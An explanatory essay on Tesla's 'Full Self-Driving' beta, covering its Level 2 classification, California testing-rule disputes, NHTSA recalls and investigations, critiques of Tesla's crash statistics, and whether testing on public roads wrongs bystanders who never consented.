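# Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta as testing without consent, and the comparison with releasing AI models

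## What was Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta, and why was it allowed on public roads?

"Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is software that Tesla, an American electric-car maker, sells as an add-on. In October 2020 the company began sending some owners a beta version for city streets. A beta is a version of a program that works but may still contain bugs, which outside users try before general release. The FSD beta steered, braked, changed lanes and turned at junctions while the owner supervised, among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who had not agreed to the test. Most betas put only their users' files at risk, but this one controlled a car. Critics called it an experiment on the public, and some have since said the same of companies that release AI models and fix them while people are using them.

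Tesla classified the beta as Level 2 on the scale of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human must constantly watch the road and supervise. A Level 3 system drives itself in certain conditions, with a human ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system is also limited to certain conditions, but it handles its own failures, for instance by stopping on the shoulder, so nobody in the car needs to step in. A Level 5 system does the same without the limit on conditions.

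### From a few owners to half a million

Tesla first released the beta to a small number of people whom its chief executive, Elon Musk, called "expert and careful drivers", according to Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech*. A notice on the car's touchscreen warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". They had to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, especially at blind corners, at crossings and in narrow streets. Some of them posted videos that same week in which their hands were not always on the wheel. The testers were also paying customers. The package cost $8,000, and within days of the release Musk announced that the price would rise to $10,000.

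Tesla was more candid with regulators about the beta's limits than the name "Full Self-Driving" suggests. In a November 2020 letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), the company said the beta could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads, among other things.

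The programme stayed small for months, and most of its drivers worked for Tesla. According to records that the California DMV (2021) released after a public-records request, the fleet had 824 cars in 37 states on 9 March 2021, 753 of them with employees and 71 with outsiders. They had driven about 153,000 miles on the feature, an average of fewer than 200 miles per car. Tesla had telephoned each participant to explain the software's limits. With the fleet about to double, it planned to send a video instead, and to vet newcomers using referrals from existing testers and driving data held for insurance.

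The early outside testers were mostly Tesla fans. Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* described a group of investors, club presidents and YouTubers whom Tesla had picked by criteria it did not publish. They signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from talking to the media and encouraged them to post videos "selectively". Since Tesla published no performance data on the beta, most of the public's information about it came from those videos.

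In September 2021 Tesla expanded access to the beta by adding a button that let any American buyer of the package request it. Admission now depended on a "Safety Score" from 0 to 100, which Tesla calculated from collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and the number of times Autopilot (Tesla's simpler, standard driver-assistance system) had shut off because the driver was not paying attention. Vice found that within 48 hours owners were tweeting about how they gamed the score. Some drove around the block repeatedly, and others avoided braking for cyclists.

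About 160,000 drivers in North America had the beta by late 2022, according to CarExpert. In February 2023 Tesla issued a recall covering 362,758 vehicles. A recall is the formal remedy a manufacturer must provide for a safety defect, and for software it is often just an update sent to the car. By August 2024 the software had about 500,000 users.

By then Tesla had dropped the word "beta". Musk had promised that version 12 "won't be beta", but when Tesla began shipping it to selected customers in January 2024, one of them reported that engineers had called it a "rough early build" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk promised Tesla's very own 'ChatGPT moment' with full self-drive technology*). Later that year Tesla renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The driver's duties did not change, and in a 2024 investigation NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, treated "FSD-Beta" and "FSD-Supervised"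 as versions of one partial automation system.

### How Tesla used what happened on the road

Tesla argued that a public beta would cover more situations than its own testing could. Musk wrote that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA" (quality assurance). The argument has some merit, because a few hundred staff cars will not meet many rare situations.

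Tesla updated the software for the whole fleet rather than having each car learn individually. When a driver took over, or the feature failed or shut off, Tesla logged the event and collected video of it. Staff then labelled and sorted the clips, as a Tesla engineer told the DMV in March 2021. The company used the clips to improve the software and sent the next version to the cars over the internet. In a December 2020 letter to the DMV, which Electrek quoted, Tesla's lawyer similarly wrote that the pilot was in a "validation and review stage" and that Tesla was using its data to refine the feature.

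Version 10 of the beta impressed some testers in September 2021, but Kim Paquette, a tester in Rhode Island, found that it failed at tasks earlier versions had managed, such as making room for oncoming traffic on narrow streets. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher, told Vice that this was to be expected, because software that gets a manoeuvre right once has not learned a skill in the human sense and may fail at the same manoeuvre the next day. Drivers who were used to one version therefore had to relearn, on public roads, where the next one would fail.

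### Why nobody in Washington had to approve it

In most countries, a new car model or vehicle technology needs government approval before launch. American carmakers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and then put them on the road, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). Afterwards, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects and can require a recall.

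Regulators wrote the federal safety standards decades ago for human drivers, and the standards require manual controls, which Teslas had. No federal standard tested how well driver-assistance software handled city streets, so Tesla didn't need permission to add the beta to cars it had already sold. Consistent with this, NHTSA said in October 2020 that Tesla had briefed it on an expansion of an existing driver-assistance system, and that it would monitor the feature closely and act against unreasonable risks.

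The Level 2 label also meant that liability for a crash stayed with the customer, because the human was still legally the driver, as Hetzner (2021) pointed out in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*.

### The dispute over California's testing rules

If there was a real legal obstacle, it was in state law. California counts a vehicle as autonomous if its technology meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. A company that tests such vehicles there needs a permit, and its test drivers must be employees, contractors or other people it has designated. It must report every crash and how often drivers had to take control from the system (a "disengagement"), and the state makes the reports public. Selling the technology requires a separate deployment permit. Mercedes-Benz had to get one in 2023 for a Level 3 system that works only on designated highways (California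 DMV, 2023), whereas Tesla's beta ran on city streets without one.

Tesla said the rules did not apply. It told the DMV, in a letter that appears in Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never Be Full Self-Driving*, that the feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". It added in December 2020 that even the final release would stay at Level 2.

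William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected this in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* in September 2021. Under SAE's standard, they observed, a feature's level depends on what its maker intends the finished version to do, and a Level 4 design does not drop to Level 2 merely because a test driver is supervising the prototype. Tesla said on its website that FSD was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman argued that this was a Level 4 intention, so the beta was a Level 4 system under test. On their reading, Tesla wrote carefully in its letters about current capabilities and avoided the question of intent.

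The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reached a similar conclusion with a stronger argument in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, a December 2021 post on a Stanford blog. He noted that the argument from SAE's standard has a gap, because the edition that California's regulations cite lacks the sentence about test vehicles. He based his own argument on the state's statute, in which the legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a human driver on board. If a supervising driver's presence were enough to make a vehicle non-autonomous, those rules would apply to nothing. Smith granted that FSD currently functioned as driver assistance, but thought the testing rules had to cover systems whose developers were aiming for a higher level of automation.

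The critics disagreed about which rule Tesla was breaking. Smith considered the selected customers to be "designated by the manufacturer", which made them test drivers under the statute. Widen and Koopman read the regulations as allowing designees to test only vehicles the manufacturer owned. On their reading, customers driving their own cars could not be testing, so Tesla was deploying an autonomous vehicle without a deployment permit.

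California's DMV sided with Tesla in November 2020. After watching demonstrations and taking technical advice from the University of California, Berkeley, it found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". Hawkins's *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos* reported that in January 2022 the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, told a state senator that the agency was "revisiting" the decision because of software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and expert opinion. Months later the agency had no timeline for its review, according to GovTech's *DMV Remains Mum on Safety Probe of Self-Driving Teslas*. In the same article, Steven Shladover, a research engineer in the Berkeley group, said that his team had given technical advice but no legal opinion, and that Tesla's design intent was plainly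 autonomous driving. The DMV appears never to have announced a result.

The DMV's approach is awkward because, if the test is what the software can do now, fewer rules apply to software that drives worse. Tesla's list of things the beta could not detect became a reason to exempt it. A test based only on intent is also difficult, since it might cover any lane-keeping feature whose maker hopes to reach full autonomy. Smith faced that difficulty in 2016, when he put Autopilot on the unregulated side of a blurry line because its users were mainly trying to get somewhere. By 2021 Tesla had added the "Full Self-Driving" name, the "beta" label and the hand-picked testers. The critics seem to have the better argument about the statute's purpose.

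### Customers in the place of safety drivers

Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, which were developing driverless taxis, also tested unfinished software on public roads among people who had not agreed to take part. But they put trained, paid safety drivers behind the wheel and filed the reports that California required. When Tesla's beta came out, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes some of Tesla's competitors, called using untrained consumers for such testing "dangerous".

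A trained driver does not guarantee a safe test, because it is hard to keep watching a machine that mostly works, even for someone paid to do it. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Federal officials blamed the driver's inattention, faulty software and the company's culture.

Vice judged Tesla's early testers generally alert and quick to intervene, and suggested this was because the beta was still so bad that nobody trusted it. Casner worried about the next stage, when the software would be good enough for drivers to relax. If he is right, supervising the software became harder as it improved, and in those same years Tesla went from a few dozen outside testers to hundreds of thousands. Tesla's testing also differed from Waymo's in who saw the failures. Waymo reported its safety drivers' takeovers to the state. When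 a Tesla customer took over, the record went to Tesla, though the customer might also post the incident on YouTube.

### Where the product stands in late 2026

California eventually acted against Tesla over its advertising. On 16 December 2025 the state decided that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names that broke state law, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Part of the evidence was the sentence about trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat, which Widen and Koopman had used to show Level 4 intent. They had warned in 2021 that if Tesla denied that intent, its marketing was misleading.

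An administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla, which had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and kept its licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has sued to overturn the decision. Its lawyers argue that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that the car is not autonomous, and that the DMV produced no consumer who had been misled, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The suit appears to be undecided. In a private case, a US appeals court in October 2026 threw out an order that had let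 California customers sue as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

Tesla has started to run cars with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. Its taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety drivers aboard and has since spread to five more cities in Texas and Florida. By September 2026 Tesla was running more than 200 cars without safety drivers, compared with more than 4,000 at Waymo, according to Condon (2026), in *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*. On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla itself had certified as meeting federal standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had reached that conclusion (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*,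 2026). The cars kept running, and the Cybercab service reached Dallas in November, when Tesla had still not publicly explained how the vehicle complies, according to The Daily Car News' *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city* (2026).

In California, Tesla's ride service has a person at the wheel. As of March 2026, it ran on the kind of permit a limousine company holds, and Tesla did not have to file autonomous-vehicle reports with the state because the software still counted as Level 2, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

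## What did investigations, recalls and safety data show?

Tesla did not need NHTSA's approval to release the beta, so the official record of the software's faults comes almost entirely from what the agency did afterwards. The agency learns about possible defects from owners' complaints, the press and carmakers. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before it.

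NHTSA investigates defects in two stages. In a preliminary evaluation, it gathers reports, questions the manufacturer and decides whether there is enough evidence to open an engineering analysis. The engineering analysis involves technical testing, further demands for data and comparisons with other makers' cars. It usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Marquette (2026) explained in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* that if NHTSA finds a safety defect and the company will not issue a recall, a panel decides whether to force one.

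### The recalls of 2021 to 2023

Tesla first recalled the beta after an October 2021 update made some cars give false warnings of imminent collisions and sometimes brake in response. It shipped a corrected version within days and recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Early in 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 more because the beta could roll slowly through stop signs, as Tesla had designed it to do.

The largest recall of the beta was the one of February 2023, number 23V-085, which covered cars that had the software or were waiting to install it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four situations in which the beta might break traffic laws or customs before the driver stepped in:

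- It might drive or turn through a junction when the light had been yellow for some time.
- It might stop too briefly at a stop sign, particularly when nobody else was at the junction.
- It might fail to adjust its speed properly where the limit changed.
- It might leave a turn-only lane in order to carry straight on.

Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths. The earliest claim dates from May 2019, about 17 months before any customer had the beta, so some of the 18 probably concern something else. Warranty claims are also a poor way to count faults like these, because an owner whose car runs a late yellow light has nothing to take in for repair, and a pedestrian who had to jump back can't file a claim.

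NHTSA had raised the four problems with Tesla on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and described the recall as voluntary. The remedy was a free software update over the internet. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla asked them to check that they had version 2022.45.10 or later, and to install the latest update if they did not. It did not ask them to stop using the beta in the meantime.

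Unlike replacing a part, a recall of this kind can reach hundreds of thousands of cars without a garage visit, but it is harder to tell whether the repair worked. Tesla wrote that the update would "improve" how the beta handled the four situations, but Tesla's recall report did not include a cause or any figure for how often the software failed before or after the update.

The biggest recall concerned Autopilot rather than the beta. *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022) reports that NHTSA moved its investigation of Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles to an engineering analysis in June 2022, when it involved 16 crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, again through a software update, to add stronger checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether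 the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

FSD monitors the road with cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and at the same time added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one of the crashes, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

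By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla had been working on an update to the warning software, which it estimated might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA suspected that even the updated system did not warn drivers properly, and it was looking at six more incidents.

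The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believed this could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thought relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The investigators wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the software could no longer see properly or that they needed to step in. Tesla obtained an extension to 23 September for eight of its answers, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request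 for EA26002-01* (2026). The analysis appears to still be open, and on the usual timetable it would end by September 2027.

### How quickly Tesla learned from a death

Tesla's main argument for a public beta was that the company would learn from what happened to its customers' cars. The crash that killed the pedestrian on 28 November 2023 is one test of that argument. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing the update to its visibility warnings the next day, 213 days after the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

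Either Tesla knew of the death early on and took seven months to report it and start on this repair, or it missed a fatal crash for seven months even though it collected video of its customers' takeovers. Neither possibility helps the argument. The second is plausible, because NHTSA has opened a separate inquiry into late crash reports from Tesla, and the company has blamed the delays on a problem in its data collection. The agency's dates concern only one update, so Tesla may also have been working on visibility in other ways before June 2024.

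Tesla fixed the 2021 braking fault in days, so it was not always slow. The kind of failure may explain the difference in speed. The 2021 fault caused false alarms in many cars at once, and drivers noticed immediately. Software that fails to detect its own loss of visibility raises no alarm and may log nothing unusual until the car hits something. Learning from the fleet seems to work best for frequent, obvious faults, which are also the ones a company's own test drivers are most likely to find.

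### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation, into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. In at least some cases the car stopped completely, then drove on while the light was still red. Other reports described cars entering oncoming lanes, or turning into a road past wrong-way signs.

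Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem there. This is how the feedback loop is supposed to work, although it took repeated failures at the same place. Other reports described cars going straight on from turn-only lanes, much like the fourth fault in the 2023 recall. Tesla had rebuilt much of the software in between, so this may be a new fault rather than a failed repair, but the danger to people at the junction is much the same either way.

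NHTSA's investigators wanted to know whether a driver could have prevented these violations. It is reasonable to expect a driver to step in when the car drifts slowly towards a kerb, but much less so when it has stopped correctly at a red light and suddenly sets off. Some owners complained that they had no warning of what the software was about to do.

By December 2025 the investigation had grown to 80 reports, and NHTSA asked Tesla in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) how many miles its cars had driven with FSD on. In January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand, because a keyword search for traffic violations had also returned many unrelated records, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). NHTSA later extended the deadline for detailed incident data to 17 April. The investigation still appears to be at the preliminary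 stage, with no recall so far.

### Tesla's claim of fewer crashes

Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven, and Tesla says its software does very well per mile. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and the chair of its board repeated the figure to shareholders. Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes", which would make FSD nearly seven times safer.

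In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation published that May and makes four main criticisms:

- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars only if an airbag went off, then compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. The second group is larger and includes many milder crashes. Federal figures for airbag crashes existed, and Tesla did not use them.
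- It compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It blamed a crash on FSD only if the software was on at impact or in the five seconds before, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel to escape a mistake and crashes six seconds later counts as driving manually.
- It relied on data that the cars transmit automatically, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the transmitter.

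All four choices favour Tesla, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. An invented example illustrates how large such effects can be. Suppose software and humans are equally safe, both having one tow-away crash per million miles on motorways and four per million in cities, but the software drives mostly on motorways and the humans mostly in cities. Suppose also that airbags go off in half of all tow-away crashes.

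| | Software | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 90 million | 30 million |
| City miles | 10 million | 70 million |
| Tow-away crashes | 90 + 40 = 130 | 30 + 280 = 310 |
| Airbag crashes | 65 | 155 |

If the analyst counts tow-away crashes for both, the software looks 2.4 times safer than the humans (310 crashes for humans against 130 for the software), purely because it drives on easier roads. If the analyst counts only airbag crashes for the software but all tow-away crashes for the humans, it looks 4.8 times safer (310 against 65), even though the true ratio is one. The senators did not accuse Tesla of mixing road types, but they asked NHTSA to make companies report road types.

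Even a perfect comparison would measure the software together with the driver supervising it. If the driver takes over whenever traffic looks difficult, the hardest miles count as manual driving, which improves the software's safety results.

The letter also quotes former Tesla workers who labelled video from customers' cars and had seen the cars hit a concrete wall and nearly hit children. People who review clips of the software's driving may see far more failures than an ordinary passenger would, so their accounts cannot establish a failure rate either. None of this proves that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. A correct comparison might still favour Tesla, and the company could publish the data needed to make one.

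### Track tests and tired supervisors

Some evidence from outside Tesla favoured the software. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track, it passed all ten test cases that researchers sampled. This suggests the software could handle basic situations, but ten is a small number. A system that failed one such case in ten would still pass ten in a row about a third of the time, and the failures that matter most on public roads are much rarer than that.

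Interviews with owners are also partly reassuring. Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of the beta and Autopilot for a 2023 study. Beta users said they had to watch the software constantly because it might do something dangerous at any moment, and many found this more stressful than driving themselves. Drivers using Autopilot, which made fewer obvious mistakes, had relaxed over time. Some let their minds wander or slept, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to defeat the check that their hands were on it. People who volunteer for interviews may not be typical, and they may not admit to everything. Still, the contrast fits NASA researcher Steve Casner's worry that supervision would weaken as the software improved.

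Tesla has not always encouraged vigilance. In 2025 Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, questioned the company about statements that an update would reduce the need for driver attention. When a customer later asked whether it was possible to text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA asked Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including that reply and Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

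### People outside the car

The public data are weakest on bystanders, who never chose to take part. In June 2026 a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). But federal crash investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The fact that a system was on shortly before a death therefore doesn't establish that it caused the death.

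People can also make the opposite mistake, because they may never learn that a system was on. When a Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026 and killed its driver, neither the police nor the press mentioned driver assistance. Tesla had told NHTSA that its system was "verified engaged", according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*. Journalists learned this by matching times and places in federal records from which Tesla had removed most of the detail. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used such redacted records to report further deaths. The records often don't show whether Autopilot or FSD was running.

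Tesla's own statistics are no better for this purpose. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist often does not slow a car enough to set off its airbags, so a count of crashes that set off airbags can miss the collisions bystanders have most reason to fear. Near misses do not appear in the federal crash data.

To tell whether FSD increased the danger to pedestrians and cyclists, researchers would need to compare how many were hit per mile by cars using FSD with how many similar drivers hit per mile in similar cars on the same streets without it. NHTSA does not routinely collect mileage for either group, although it has now asked Tesla for mileage figures in both of its open investigations into FSD's driving.

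## Was the beta an experiment on people who had not consented?

Nobody yet knows whether FSD made the streets more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists, but critics objected that Tesla had never asked for their consent. In 2021, after Tesla released version 9 of the beta, Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* warned that other road users were unknowingly part of "an ongoing experiment that they did not consent to". Bryan Reimer, who researches vehicle automation at MIT, told the magazine that Tesla's drivers might have some idea of the extra risk they were taking, but the people around them did not know that a test vehicle was nearby. A Vice writer had made the same point earlier that year. Owners had to accept lengthy terms to join the programme, but the writer objected that "I never signed any terms and conditions" and that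 on a public road "we are all beta testers".

Set out as an argument, the consent objection has four premises:

1. The beta was a test, which Tesla ran in order to learn something.
2. The test put bystanders at risk.
3. Nobody may expose people to the risks of a test without their informed consent or, where that is impossible, the approval of someone entitled to decide for them (substitute consent).
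4. Tesla obtained neither.

If all four are true, Tesla wronged even the bystanders whom its cars passed safely.

### A test, or just an unfinished product

Before the FSD beta existed, Brad Templeton, a software developer who writes about self-driving cars, questioned Tesla's use of the word "beta" for Autopilot. In *Tesla's use of the phrase "beta test"*, Templeton (2019) argued that Tesla was misusing the term to tell people that the product was unfinished. Customers did help to test Autopilot, by reporting bugs and through the data their cars sent back, but Templeton thought this was true of every product today, even after release. He argued that real beta testers are few, usually don't pay, try to break the software, and don't trust their lives to it. He suspected a legal motive for the label, since a customer who has agreed to be a beta tester can hardly claim not to have been warned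 about bugs.

This is a fair reply about Autopilot, but it works less well for the FSD beta, released in October 2020. Templeton accepted that Tesla's "early access" programme, in which a limited number of customers tried new features, was actual beta testing. The FSD beta began in much the same way, with hand-picked drivers. When version 9 came out, Musk warned drivers of "unknown issues" and asked them to "please be paranoid". Tesla expected the beta to fail and relied on drivers to catch the failures, whereas a company that collects data from a finished product expects it to work and learns from the exceptions. By 2024, the software had half a million users and was no longer labelled a beta, so it was closer to the ordinary product Templeton had in mind.

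Philosophers have argued about a broader use of the word "experiment". *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have used it too little for anyone to judge its benefits and risks from experience. On this view, introducing it into society is a social experiment, whatever the company calls it. The philosopher Martin Peterson objected that this replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable, as van de Poel acknowledged in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (Peterson, 2017) considers three possible reasons for adopting the idea and criticises each.

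Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, defines "experiment" more strictly. In *Experiments*, Hansson (2015) defines it as an intervention in the thing under study, in a set-up that makes at least part of the outcome predictable and repeatable. His example of loose usage is Israel's decision to raise its speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 km/h in 1993 and to 110 in 1995. The head of the road-safety authority called this an "experiment", but it had no protocol and no rule for stopping early. Doctors demanded the kind of ethical review that medical experiments get, but the government ignored them, and more people died on the roads.

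The lack of a protocol in the Israeli case made the change a poor experiment but no safer for the people on the road, so Tesla can't defend the beta merely by showing that it wasn't strictly an experiment. The beta partly meets Hansson's standard. Tesla changed the software, recorded what happened and changed it again, but it had no control group and appears never to have published a rule for when it would stop. The consent objection doesn't depend on the strict definition, because it is enough that Tesla exposed people to software of unknown reliability partly to find out how reliable it was.

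### Learner drivers and supervised software

Everyone who drives puts other people at risk without asking them, so Templeton thought the useful question was "how much risk, and for what goal?" The public accepts the risk of ordinary driving for convenience, and the higher risk of student drivers because they will become better drivers. On this view, the public might also accept some risk from software that could one day be much safer than human drivers.

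The comparison with learner drivers holds up to a point, since a learner also has a supervisor who must be ready to step in. But legislatures decided to let learners on the road and set the terms, and a learner has to pass a test before driving alone. The Vice writer marked a video of version 8.2 in San Jose as if it were a driving test. In about half an hour, the car tried to drive down railway tracks, entered a parking garage by mistake and cut off another vehicle, and the driver had to stop it from running over a row of posts. One video can't establish a failure rate, though the writer had picked it as typical of such videos. A faulty update also puts the same bad habit into thousands of cars at once, whereas a learner's bad habit affects only one.

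A bolder defence is that supervised software adds no risk, because an attentive driver corrects its mistakes before they matter. The public data can't confirm or refute this for the beta. In 2019 Templeton thought testing Autopilot was clearly not especially dangerous, although Tesla had repeatedly refused to supply the real numbers. But Autopilot was mostly a motorway system, and motorways have few pedestrians. In October 2020 Tesla certainly exposed bystanders to a risk of unknown size, after warning its own customers to expect mistakes.

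A doctor who secretly gives patients an untested drug wrongs them even if the drug works, because patients have a right to refuse any treatment. But pedestrians have no matching right to refuse ordinary traffic. If supervised FSD turned out to be exactly as safe as ordinary driving, a pedestrian could still complain that Tesla had used her, and perhaps filmed her, for its own purposes, but that would be a much smaller complaint. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much risk FSD added, more than the people who raise it suggest.

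### Consent that nobody could collect

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1978, in which a national commission set out three principles:

- **Respect for persons:** people should normally enter research voluntarily and with adequate information.
- **Beneficence:** researchers should keep harm to a minimum and pursue only studies whose benefits outweigh it.
- **Justice:** the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly.

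In 1991 the US government wrote these principles into a regulation called the Common Rule, which normally requires informed consent. Twenty federal agencies and departments apply it to research they conduct or fund, according to Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*. They include the Department of Transportation, which NHTSA is part of.

Tesla paid for its own test, so the Common Rule did not apply. Even with federal money, it might not have applied. The rule protects "human subjects", including people whose surroundings a researcher manipulates to obtain information about them, and Goedicke and colleagues leave open whether a passing pedestrian qualifies. They think testing autonomous vehicles does count as "research", which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Tesla could dispute that, since it was studying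 its own product and published almost nothing.

Private funding does not seem to justify owing bystanders less. Joost Mollen, an ethicist at Delft, argued in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* that private tests can be just as risky as public ones, take place in the same streets and often have the same goals (Mollen, 2024). Mollen was less certain whether university researchers have special professional duties that would justify a difference. Treating private research differently also gives researchers a way to avoid review. When Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether moods were contagious, Cornell University's ethics board decided that the university's researchers needed no review, because Facebook had already collected the data. American law does regulate some privately funded research. A drug company that funds its own clinical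 trial still has to follow the Food and Drug Administration's consent rules.

Even a carmaker that wanted everyone's consent could not have asked for it, because nobody can list in advance the people a car will pass during a test on public roads, and it is hard to find them afterwards. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, calls this the identification problem. Without such a list, the company can't obtain consent, let people withdraw, tell them afterwards what happened or give extra protection to the vulnerable. The problem is milder for Facebook, which knows whose feeds it has changed, and for Amazon, which knows who works in a warehouse where it is trying out a robot. People also can't use a public street where a car is being tested without taking part in the test, which Mollen calls "coupling", so they can refuse only by staying away.

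Van de Poel adds that asking everyone for consent might be undesirable even if it were possible, because a single refusal could block a technology no matter how much good it would do. So the consent objection fails if it means that Tesla should have asked each pedestrian.

Goedicke and colleagues offer a more practical standard, taken from emergency medicine. Researchers sometimes need to study treatments for people who arrive unconscious and can't consent. US rules allow such studies without presuming the patients' consent. An ethics board judges each study, and the researchers must consult the communities the patients will come from and publish the results. For road tests, Goedicke and colleagues argue, a public authority can take the board's role. But it needs information to give informed consent on the public's behalf, so they want companies to share data on how their test vehicles operate,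 with more detail on crashes, near-crashes and takeovers. Sharing this data would also warn other companies of dangerous situations and give the public some benefit while the technology is still unfinished.

One weakness of the analogy is that the treatment in an emergency study may save the patient's life, whereas a cyclist gets nothing from a passing Tesla. Data sharing only partly makes up for this, because it benefits the public as a whole but does little for the person the car hits. Goedicke and colleagues themselves call data sharing an imperfect proxy for consent. Still, a carmaker can meet this standard, so it is reasonable to ask whether Tesla did.

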